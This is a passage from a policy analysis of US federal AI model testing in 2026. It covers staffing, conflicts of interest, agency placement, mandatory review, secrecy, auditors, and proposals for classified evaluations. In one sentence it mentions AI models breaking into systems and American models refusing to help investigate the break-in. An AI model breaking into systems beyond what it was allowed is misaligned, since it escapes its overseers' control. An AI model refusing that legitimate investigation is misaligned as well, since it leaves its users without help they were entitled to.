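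The layoffs at NIST in October 2025 affected AI testing less than the headlines suggested. NIST dismissed fewer than 40 people, who worked on programmes for small manufacturers and business quality, according to an Axios report relayed by HotNews.ro in *Concedierile lui Trump amenință să compromită planul de acțiune al Casei Albe*. A judge temporarily blocked the dismissals, but an industry source predicted that the cuts would be permanent and that contractors would take over technical work across the Commerce Department.

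CISA lost far more people. According to MeriTalk, it had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in April 2026 than in January 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting a further $707 million. The budget office argued that CISA had concentrated on censorship instead of protecting critical systems. Government Executive expected Congress to change the proposal significantly (*Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget*, 2026). The Institute for Progress found that CISA's remaining staff also had no access to Mythos, one of the newest tools, weeks after Anthropic released it to its partners.

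### Direct hiring and higher pay

An agency normally has to advertise a federal job, rank the applicants and give preference to veterans. If candidates are scarce or the need is critical, the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can grant direct-hire authority, which lets the agency skip the ranking and the preference. This makes hiring faster but does not raise the salary.

The Center can offer higher pay through senior scientific posts or the "excepted service", which covers jobs outside the ordinary hiring rules. The Institute for Progress recommends these for team leaders and senior researchers, whose pay would otherwise be limited to the top of the regular scale. The law still limits pay for these posts, and Kratsios told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

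Still, some well-qualified people are willing to accept less, as Christiano and Burns did. Faster hiring would not have kept Burns in the job, and it does not help while the Center has no vacancies. NIST's careers page marks each of the six teams as "not hiring at this time", without giving a reason. The most useful first step would be to fund more permanent posts. Direct hire and special pay could then be used to fill them.

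### Borrowed staff and fellowships

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or an eligible non-profit for up to two years, and can possibly extend the loan by two more. The home institution usually keeps paying the person's salary, and the agency can reimburse some or all of it. An academic could join the Center this way without giving up a permanent post. Private companies can't lend staff under this law, so an AI developer can't use it to lend the Center an employee who would test the developer's own product.

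Federal agencies can also lend people to each other. If the NSA sends a hacking specialist to the Center and keeps paying him, the Center gains an expert at no cost, and he probably already has a clearance. But the NSA loses him for that time and may need him for its own benchmark, and the government as a whole has no more experts than before. Borrowing is also useful only if the person knows the subject, as the two CIA employees on the White House biosecurity team show.

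The Institute for Progress sees both kinds of loan as temporary help that would not be enough even for a limited version of the Center. This seems right, because a visiting specialist can help build a biology test in a year, but after she leaves, the Center needs someone to maintain the test and remember why its questions were included.

Fellowships bring in people earlier in their careers. The Center's applied systems team takes part in the National Research Council's associateship programme, which the National Academies run and which accepts applications in February and August. Two rounds a year is too slow to fill an urgent gap, but the programme can introduce researchers to government work. The EPIC Act, a bill that Congress had not passed when the Institute for Progress wrote, would create a foundation for NIST through which private donors could pay for larger fellowship programmes.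 If AI companies donated, the foundation would need rules to stop them from influencing who is chosen.

Kratsios wants specialists to come for "tours of duty" and then return to industry. This would bring in people with recent knowledge of AI models, which goes out of date quickly. But frequent turnover would worsen the Center's lack of continuity. It would be safer to use short tours for specialists and keep permanent staff in charge of each team.

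### Tech Force

The US Tech Force, the government's newest recruitment programme for technologists, launched in December 2025 and had brought in ten people by late May 2026, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In the June 2026 order, Trump told OPM to expand cyber hiring through the programme within 60 days, by 1 August.

Ten recruits in about five months is slow, even allowing for the time it takes to set up a new programme and check applicants' backgrounds. The Tech Force also serves the whole government, so some recruits may do work unrelated to testing AI models, such as rebuilding an agency's payment system. The programme will help AI testing most if OPM reserves some places for the Center, CISA and sector agencies, and looks for people who have tested models or investigated software flaws.

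### National laboratories, contracts and research agreements

The Energy Department's laboratories can supply complete teams. They employ nuclear physicists, chemists, biologists and computer scientists, many with security clearances, and they have secure buildings. Contractors operate nearly all the laboratories, so most laboratory staff are not on the federal pay scale. Ten laboratories have belonged to TRAINS from the start, so the Center can consult people there without hiring them.

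The laboratories' main success in this field is the nuclear agency's work with Anthropic. The Institute for Progress expects other departments to help build tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. But a laboratory has its own priorities and will need money for any sustained work. It also lacks the Center's detailed knowledge of a particular company's model. The laboratories are best used for subjects where secrecy or rare equipment matters most.

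An agency can also pay a company to write or run tests. A contractor can hire quickly and set its own salaries, and the agency can end the contract when the work is done. But the agency still needs its own experts to write the requirements and notice mistakes. If contractors replaced NIST's technical staff, as the industry source predicted, NIST would be less able to judge what it was buying.

The Center has research agreements with Scale AI and with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. NIST announced the OpenMined agreement as a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and data with a partner but cannot pay it. This is attractive to an organisation with $10 million a year, but the partner must have its own reason to do the work and may want to publish or sell the results.

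Scale's first benchmark, the chemistry exam DualChem, appeared about 20 months after the partners announced their agreement. That is slow given how quickly models improve, though later benchmarks may take less time now that the partners have a method. The more recent OpenMined agreement has not produced a comparable result.

### How Britain recruits

AISI has recruited more specialists without paying much more than the US government does. Most of its offers to researchers and engineers are between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $87,000 to $194,000 at an assumed rate of $1.34 to the pound), including an allowance for technical skills, according to the job site Jobs Radar. The top of that range is almost the same as the highest ordinary federal salary in Washington. The employer's pension contribution is extra.

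British pay may still be more competitive for its local job market, because AISI is based in London, where technology salaries are generally lower than in San Francisco. The technical allowance also lets it pay an engineer more than an ordinary civil servant without changing everybody else's salary.

The larger difference is that Britain has funded the posts and continues to fill them. In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was advertising roles including *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* (2026) and *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). It tells applicants that it has "direct lines" to the prime minister's office. The chance to influence a government may attract researchers who could earn more elsewhere.

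According to the AI Security Institute, its leaders come from both industry and government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. He is also a temporary head, but he took over an organisation with far more money and staff.

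AISI has tested more than 30 models, and the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations, but they suggest that the Center is productive for its size.

The Center could copy the technical allowance and the steady recruitment without a change in its legal position. The close connection between testers and the head of government would be harder to copy, because it depends on how much a president wants to hear from them.

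### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. A former OpenAI engineer may know which tests the company's models pass easily and where their safeguards are weak. She may also have friends there, or shares that will rise in value if those models do well.

Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit who owns shares in an AI company would have to sell them or stay out of any test that could affect the company's value. Ethics rules also normally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency decides it needs them. These rules are easier to follow in a large organisation. If two members of a four-person cyber team had recently come from OpenAI, half the team might have to sit out a test of OpenAI's next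 model. With 20 people on the team, the Center could give the work to others.

Burns's removal was a much cruder way of dealing with the problem. The Center could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, but Anthropic is one of the main developers, so he would have had to leave an important part of the director's job to a deputy. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and his time at OpenAI seems not to have counted against him. If officials reject anyone who has worked for a company the president dislikes, they will lose good candidates, and remaining staff will have reason to doubt that their jobs are safe.

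The prospect of leaving government also creates a conflict of interest. Someone on a two-year appointment soon has to think about her next job, and the companies she tests are among the most likely employers. Officials negotiating for a job with a company are barred from working on matters that affect it, but a tester might go easy on a company long before negotiations start. She might instead be especially thorough, since a reputation for finding serious flaws is also valuable.

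A departing tester also knows which questions are in the secret tests. If she joins a developer, the company could train its next model to do well on them, even if she reveals only their general subject. The Center can reduce this risk by limiting how many people see each set of questions and by replacing some questions after a tester leaves. It could also have two people mark important results independently, one of whom has never worked for the company.

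Using outside testers shifts the conflict of interest to them. A private evaluator that depends on a developer for access or income has a reason not to upset it, and the Associated Press noted that AI companies can limit such firms' access or stop using them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own evaluators.

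AISI provides some evidence that industry experience does not necessarily make testers lenient. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet The Star reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Google's Gemini. Outsiders can see many of those findings because AISI publishes its research, but they cannot check the Center's testers in this way because the testers' reports have not been published since the summer of 2026.

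## How could the programmes be organised?

Designing federal AI testing means deciding which agency runs it, whether companies have to take part, how much the public sees, and whether government staff or outside auditors do the testing. The Trump administration has settled some of these questions by order and others informally. Members of Congress and outside groups have proposed changes to all of them.

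### Where the testing sits

One way to compare the organisations that could run this work is to consider how each would handle the same result. Suppose testers find that an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, can guide someone with a biology degree through a step in making a dangerous virus, and that people without specialist training usually fail at this step. Somebody has to see this result, understand how serious it is, and persuade or force the developer to respond.

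One advantage of a civilian centre is that companies already work with one. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, told the White House in *CAISI Letter* that the Center's experts had become a trusted resource for leading developers. OpenAI has also asked for the Center to have more money and responsibilities. A civilian body can share findings with university researchers more easily than an intelligence agency can.

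The Center's main weakness is that no statute sets out its role. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its present duties into law, according to Transformer. The bill also calls for a study of moving the Center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead. They worry that Commerce's main job, promoting economic growth, could conflict with reporting a danger when the report would delay a profitable product.

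Other proposals would keep the work at Commerce but make it much larger. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes an expanded Center that would have its own high-security computers and could give the president emergency assessments. The Center would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for Commerce. FFRDCs are research organisations, typically run by a university or non-profit with federal money, that can compete with industry for staff more easily than government offices can.

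The argument for involving the NSA is that it has its own hackers and secret knowledge of foreign ones. Budd called its expertise "world-class" and wanted it to work alongside the Center. The June 2026 order already lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered. Three days later, in NSPM-11, Trump gave security agencies until October to set up a programme with AI companies that includes joint red-teaming, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But the June order's classified tests measure only hacking, so the virus result might never become known.

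Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would put compulsory reviews in the Energy Department. Its laboratories already have scientists with security clearances, and the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The NNSA's work with Anthropic shows that the department can test a company's model against secret information, but it has less experience than the Center in testing many companies' models for different dangers.

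A hub such as TRAINS borrows experts from other agencies instead of gathering them in one place. A biologist from the National Institutes of Health, for example, could help judge the virus result without leaving her job. But borrowed experts have other duties, and a hub still needs a host to handle the models and keep the tests running.

| Home of the testing | Who would see the virus result | Who could act on it |
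|---|---|---|
| Civilian centre set up by statute | The centre's staff, the developer and agencies that the centre told | The developer, or the commerce secretary through export controls |
| NSA | Possibly nobody, unless it tested for biology as well as hacking | Officials could warn the developer, but the June 2026 order gives them no power to block a model |
| Energy Department, with compulsory reviews | Laboratory scientists, even if the developer would have preferred no review | The department, as far as the new law allowed |
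| Hub such as TRAINS | The host agency and specialists from several departments | Each agency within its own powers; HHS could alert hospitals but not restrain the developer |

Moving the testers would not by itself make officials use their findings. The Center's director reportedly had a briefing on what Mythos and Fable could do, but according to Transformer, the decision to restrict the models resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Britain's AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has regular ways of passing its findings to regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

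The best arrangement is probably a civilian centre, set up by statute, that also acts as the hub. It would keep the relationships with companies, while the NSA and the Energy Department ran the tests that need their secrets. Congress could also require a named official to respond in writing to any serious finding within a few days. In the virus example, that official could still decide to do nothing, but there would be a record of who decided and why.

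### Voluntary or required

The White House favours a voluntary review because it is quick to start and unlikely to delay American companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until earlier in 2026, has warned that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow the release of new models. Supporters of compulsory testing reply that a developer can avoid a voluntary review when it matters most. In July the Congressional Research Service asked Congress to consider whether the voluntary approach is enough, or whether safety and security concerns justify federal requirements for testing before release.

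On 3 August, five Democratic senators criticised the present system on different grounds in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly argued that the administration's case-by-case decision-making itself harmed American competitiveness, because customers who can't predict whether officials will suspend a model may choose a Chinese one. The senators wanted a statute with clear standards. In the meantime, they asked which officials judged a model's risk and how a company could challenge a restriction.

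Their evidence for a shift towards Chinese models is thin. They pointed out that shares in one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the government's action against Anthropic, but a share price can rise for many reasons. They also cited a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, because American models refused to help. That case is about companies' safeguards more than government reviews. Their general point about predictability is stronger, since Anthropic had only hours to withdraw two products worldwide.

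Several bills would replace or add to the voluntary system. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation of models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) mentions bipartisan legislation on shutting down dangerous AI systems.

| Bill | Main provision on AI testing or control | Last reported stage in 2026 |
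|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory reviews by the Energy Department | Pending in June |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Evaluation of certain models before deployment | Proposed, as of July |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers must have a licensed outside auditor | Discussion draft in July |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Makes the Center permanent but keeps its work much as it is | Committee took it up in late June |
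| FRONTIER Act | Company risk management and independent evaluation | Under consideration in late October |
| H.R. 9917 | Government intervention to shut down dangerous AI systems | Before the House in October |

None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse. Most Democrats thought the draft Great American AI Act would override state AI laws too broadly, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

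The bills would also do very different things. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, would require a company to hire a licensed auditor but allow it to ignore the auditor's recommendations. The company could release the model even if the auditor reported the virus result.

Experience so far supports putting any requirement in a statute. Biden made reporting compulsory by executive order, and Trump ended the requirement on his first day back in office. Experience also suggests keeping any requirement narrow, because the Center has perhaps 30 people and most models would have to wait if every developer had to submit every model.

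Congress could limit the duty to the few companies with the most capable models and give the government a fixed period for its tests. If officials missed the deadline, the company could release the model. Companies under the duty could no longer quietly avoid a review, and the deadline would answer much of Sacks's objection about delay. Developers might still not cooperate willingly, so the law would have to specify some of the access that testers need.

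### Secret or public

The Center used to publish many of its assessments of Chinese models. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including then National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center to stop while agencies carried out the new order. The report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites people familiar with the matter, who said the White House had also told the Center to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Center continued to test models internally.

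The same people described a dispute over control. Cairncross and Bessent had pushed for evaluations to give more weight to security, and the order was a win for them. Other officials thought it gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her published statement did not address the halt.

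The halt was not complete. Khanna (2026) cited a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that NIST posted in July, more than a month after the Journal's report. In it, the Center and AISI found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. The GLM-5.2 assessment therefore seems to be the last evaluation that the Center published on its own.

Members of both parties objected to the restrictions. On 26 June Budd asked the White House to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on it and businesses use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce why officials had blocked the reports and why the Center had reportedly stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Under the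 AI Action Plan, the Center was to publish such results "as appropriate", which lets officials withhold some but hardly suggests a general halt.

When officials announced that the August framework was finished, they would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 9 September the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation led 28 organisations in asking Trump to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists groups as politically distant as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress.

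The coalition accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework. But it argued that the public should know the standards, because officials get early access to powerful technology and, with it, the power to restrict what everyone else can use. A framework known only to the largest companies could also put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The coalition did not ask for the Center's test reports.

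The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September to enforce a request under the Freedom of Information Act, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. The law lets the government withhold properly classified documents, but the framework is reportedly unclassified.

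The government has good security reasons to withhold some results. If it reported that an unreleased model can break into a common type of server, thieves would know which model to steal. Details of a failed safeguard help others get past it, and a description of the test may reveal what American intelligence knows. In the virus example, naming the step that the model makes easier could help an attacker. Developers may also share less if they expect the government to publish information about their unreleased products.

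This case is much weaker for the reports that the Center published. Most were about open-weight models that anyone could download and test, so secrecy kept little from a capable attacker. AISI has published detailed results for Mythos Preview without revealing its unpublished tasks. The Cato Institute (2026) accepts secrecy for details that could help hackers, but sees no reason to hide safer information such as the definition of a covered model.

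The Associated Press compared AI testing with the government's crash tests of cars, whose results officials share with the public. The comparison supports openness about methods, but AI test results, unlike crash results, could help someone cause harm. A sensible rule would be to publish the framework and general method now, and the results for a closed model once it is on sale and the developer has fixed any problems the tests found. The test tasks would stay secret.

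The hardest case would be an open-weight model that produced the advice about the virus, because nobody could withdraw the model. A public warning might lead DNA suppliers to check orders more carefully, but attackers would also learn which model to use. Officials could warn the suppliers privately first, then publish the overall finding without the biological details.

### Government testers or outside auditors

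Under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six AI companies are to rely largely on outside auditors to check their controls on dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. The auditors and the companies' internal teams report to an independent committee of the board, according to Crowell & Moring.

The Accord says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". It resembles the voluntary promises that Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023, though models have become much more powerful since then. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among companies to slow AI development.

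Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders. He told the Associated Press that government evaluators now had an "unclear mission". The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

An auditor and a government tester do different jobs. An auditor under the Accord checks whether a company's controls work as intended. In the virus example, she might confirm that the filter blocked nearly all dangerous requests and report this to the board. She would not necessarily measure what the model could do without the filter, and the Accord does not appear to require a report to the government. The Center's testers look directly for the dangerous ability and can tell other agencies about it.

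Outside auditors can pay market salaries, add staff quickly and work inside a company for months, while the Center's teams are small and not hiring. They are also less exposed to presidential pressure. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both promoted independent evaluators. States are also moving toward outside audits. Illinois requires safety audits, and new California laws create a way to validate auditors.

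The drawback is that the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Developers may also have reasons to exaggerate. One expert told Axios that companies were raising alarms "for good reasons" but also had an economic incentive to promote what their models could do, which made it more important for the government to be able to check. An auditor without a security clearance also could not draw on classified knowledge.

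The two kinds of work could be combined, with auditors examining every large developer's controls and the government's few specialists concentrating on the most dangerous abilities. Auditors would need common standards and a duty to report serious findings to the government. The draft Great American AI Act would create part of this system by having the Center license and oversee auditing organisations.

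### Who the testers answer to

Trump announced the temporary Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

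None of the four leads the Center or the Commerce Department. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this could overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The group could still help the testers, since Kupor's office controls federal hiring rules.

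The Center's reporting line has also become less clear. It formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but the Associated Press wrote in November that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named because of possible consequences for current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

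Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings, perhaps to please technology companies. In the virus example, an adviser worried about an important product launch might ask the testers to describe the danger as uncertain. Others hope that being closer to Trump will bring the Center more influence and money. The hope for influence has some basis, because the Center had little say in the action against Anthropic when the Center was further from the White House.

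There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But officials have already removed one director, partly because of his former employer, and restricted what the Center publishes. In Britain, AISI still publishes critical findings about leading models even though its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, which suggests that closeness to a head of government need not make testers timid.

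Much of the protection against officials misstating the Center's findings comes from publishing them. The Center had published its scores, so readers could see that Lutnick had overstated the American lead in 2025. Readers lose that check when the reporting line is informal and the results are unpublished. Congress could restore some of that check, even for secret work, by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the Center to send its original findings to the relevant committees.

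### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

A memo by Mingyan Liu, which the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October 2026, would keep the June 2026 order but split up the work. At present the NSA helps to set the hacking threshold and decides which models cross it. Liu would have FFRDCs do the testing in between. She names four candidates: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The full text, in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), sets out five steps:

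1. The agencies named in the order write the classified tests.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre, which gets access directly from the developer.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps complete records.
4. It reports in secret whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short or is "undetermined", along with its methods and their limits.
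5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Independent assessors examine a service's security, but federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

Liu estimates that the programme would cost $30–75 million in its first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It would use about 38 to 58 staff-years annually, including 20 to 30 for testing 15 to 30 models, or roughly one staff-year per evaluation. The total is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres. These figures are rough, and Liu says the department would need to make its own estimate. The department could also begin with a smaller one-year pilot.

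She gives two reasons for not using the Center. It has too little money and staff to produce enough evaluations within 30 days, and it is not one of the national security bodies that the order puts in charge. The first reason is weak, because her plan needs two to five times the Center's annual budget from Congress even after the first year, and the same money would let the Center hire many more people. The research centres' experience of classified work is a better argument for using them instead.

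The proposed location would make the testers more independent of AI developers than of the Defense Department. Agencies with a role under the order sponsor all four centres, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A separate written record would still make it harder for the NSA's director to ignore a result without explanation. Government auditors have criticised some FFRDCs for non-competitive contracts and drifting beyond their original tasks. Liu regards these as management problems that do not reduce the quality of the technical work.

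The "undetermined" category is one of the plan's best features, because a tester limited to yes or no would have to hide any statistical doubt. The memo does not say what the NSA's director should do with an "undetermined" result.

Participation would remain voluntary. Liu expects more developers to join if a neutral body applies the tests, because developers can't see the tests and can't tell whether officials treat every company alike. A neutral body could plausibly attract companies that fear unfair treatment, but a company with a dangerous result to hide could still stay away.

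The test reports would also stay secret, so outsiders would gain little new information about models. Because the plan keeps the order's benchmark unchanged, a research centre would test for hacking and could miss the virus result. The Defense Department would have to add biological tests, and the agencies would have to agree on who should receive the results.

Under her second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, invite comments and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get covered models before the public does. A partner would have to do significant work for critical infrastructure, protect the model from theft and keep records of how it used the model. Its commercial gain would also have to be in proportion to the public benefit. Doing business with the developer would not disqualify a company, but could not be the reason for choosing it.

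The memo cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a warning. CISA set it up in 2021 to work with industry, drew its first members largely from big cloud and security companies, and never published clear criteria for joining. CISA's advisory committee later told it to explain how membership worked.

Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, and updating them would cost less than $1 million a year. NIST could start before Congress settles any of the larger questions, and the criteria would not have to reveal any classified tests. A rural hospital or small utility could then see whether it qualified.
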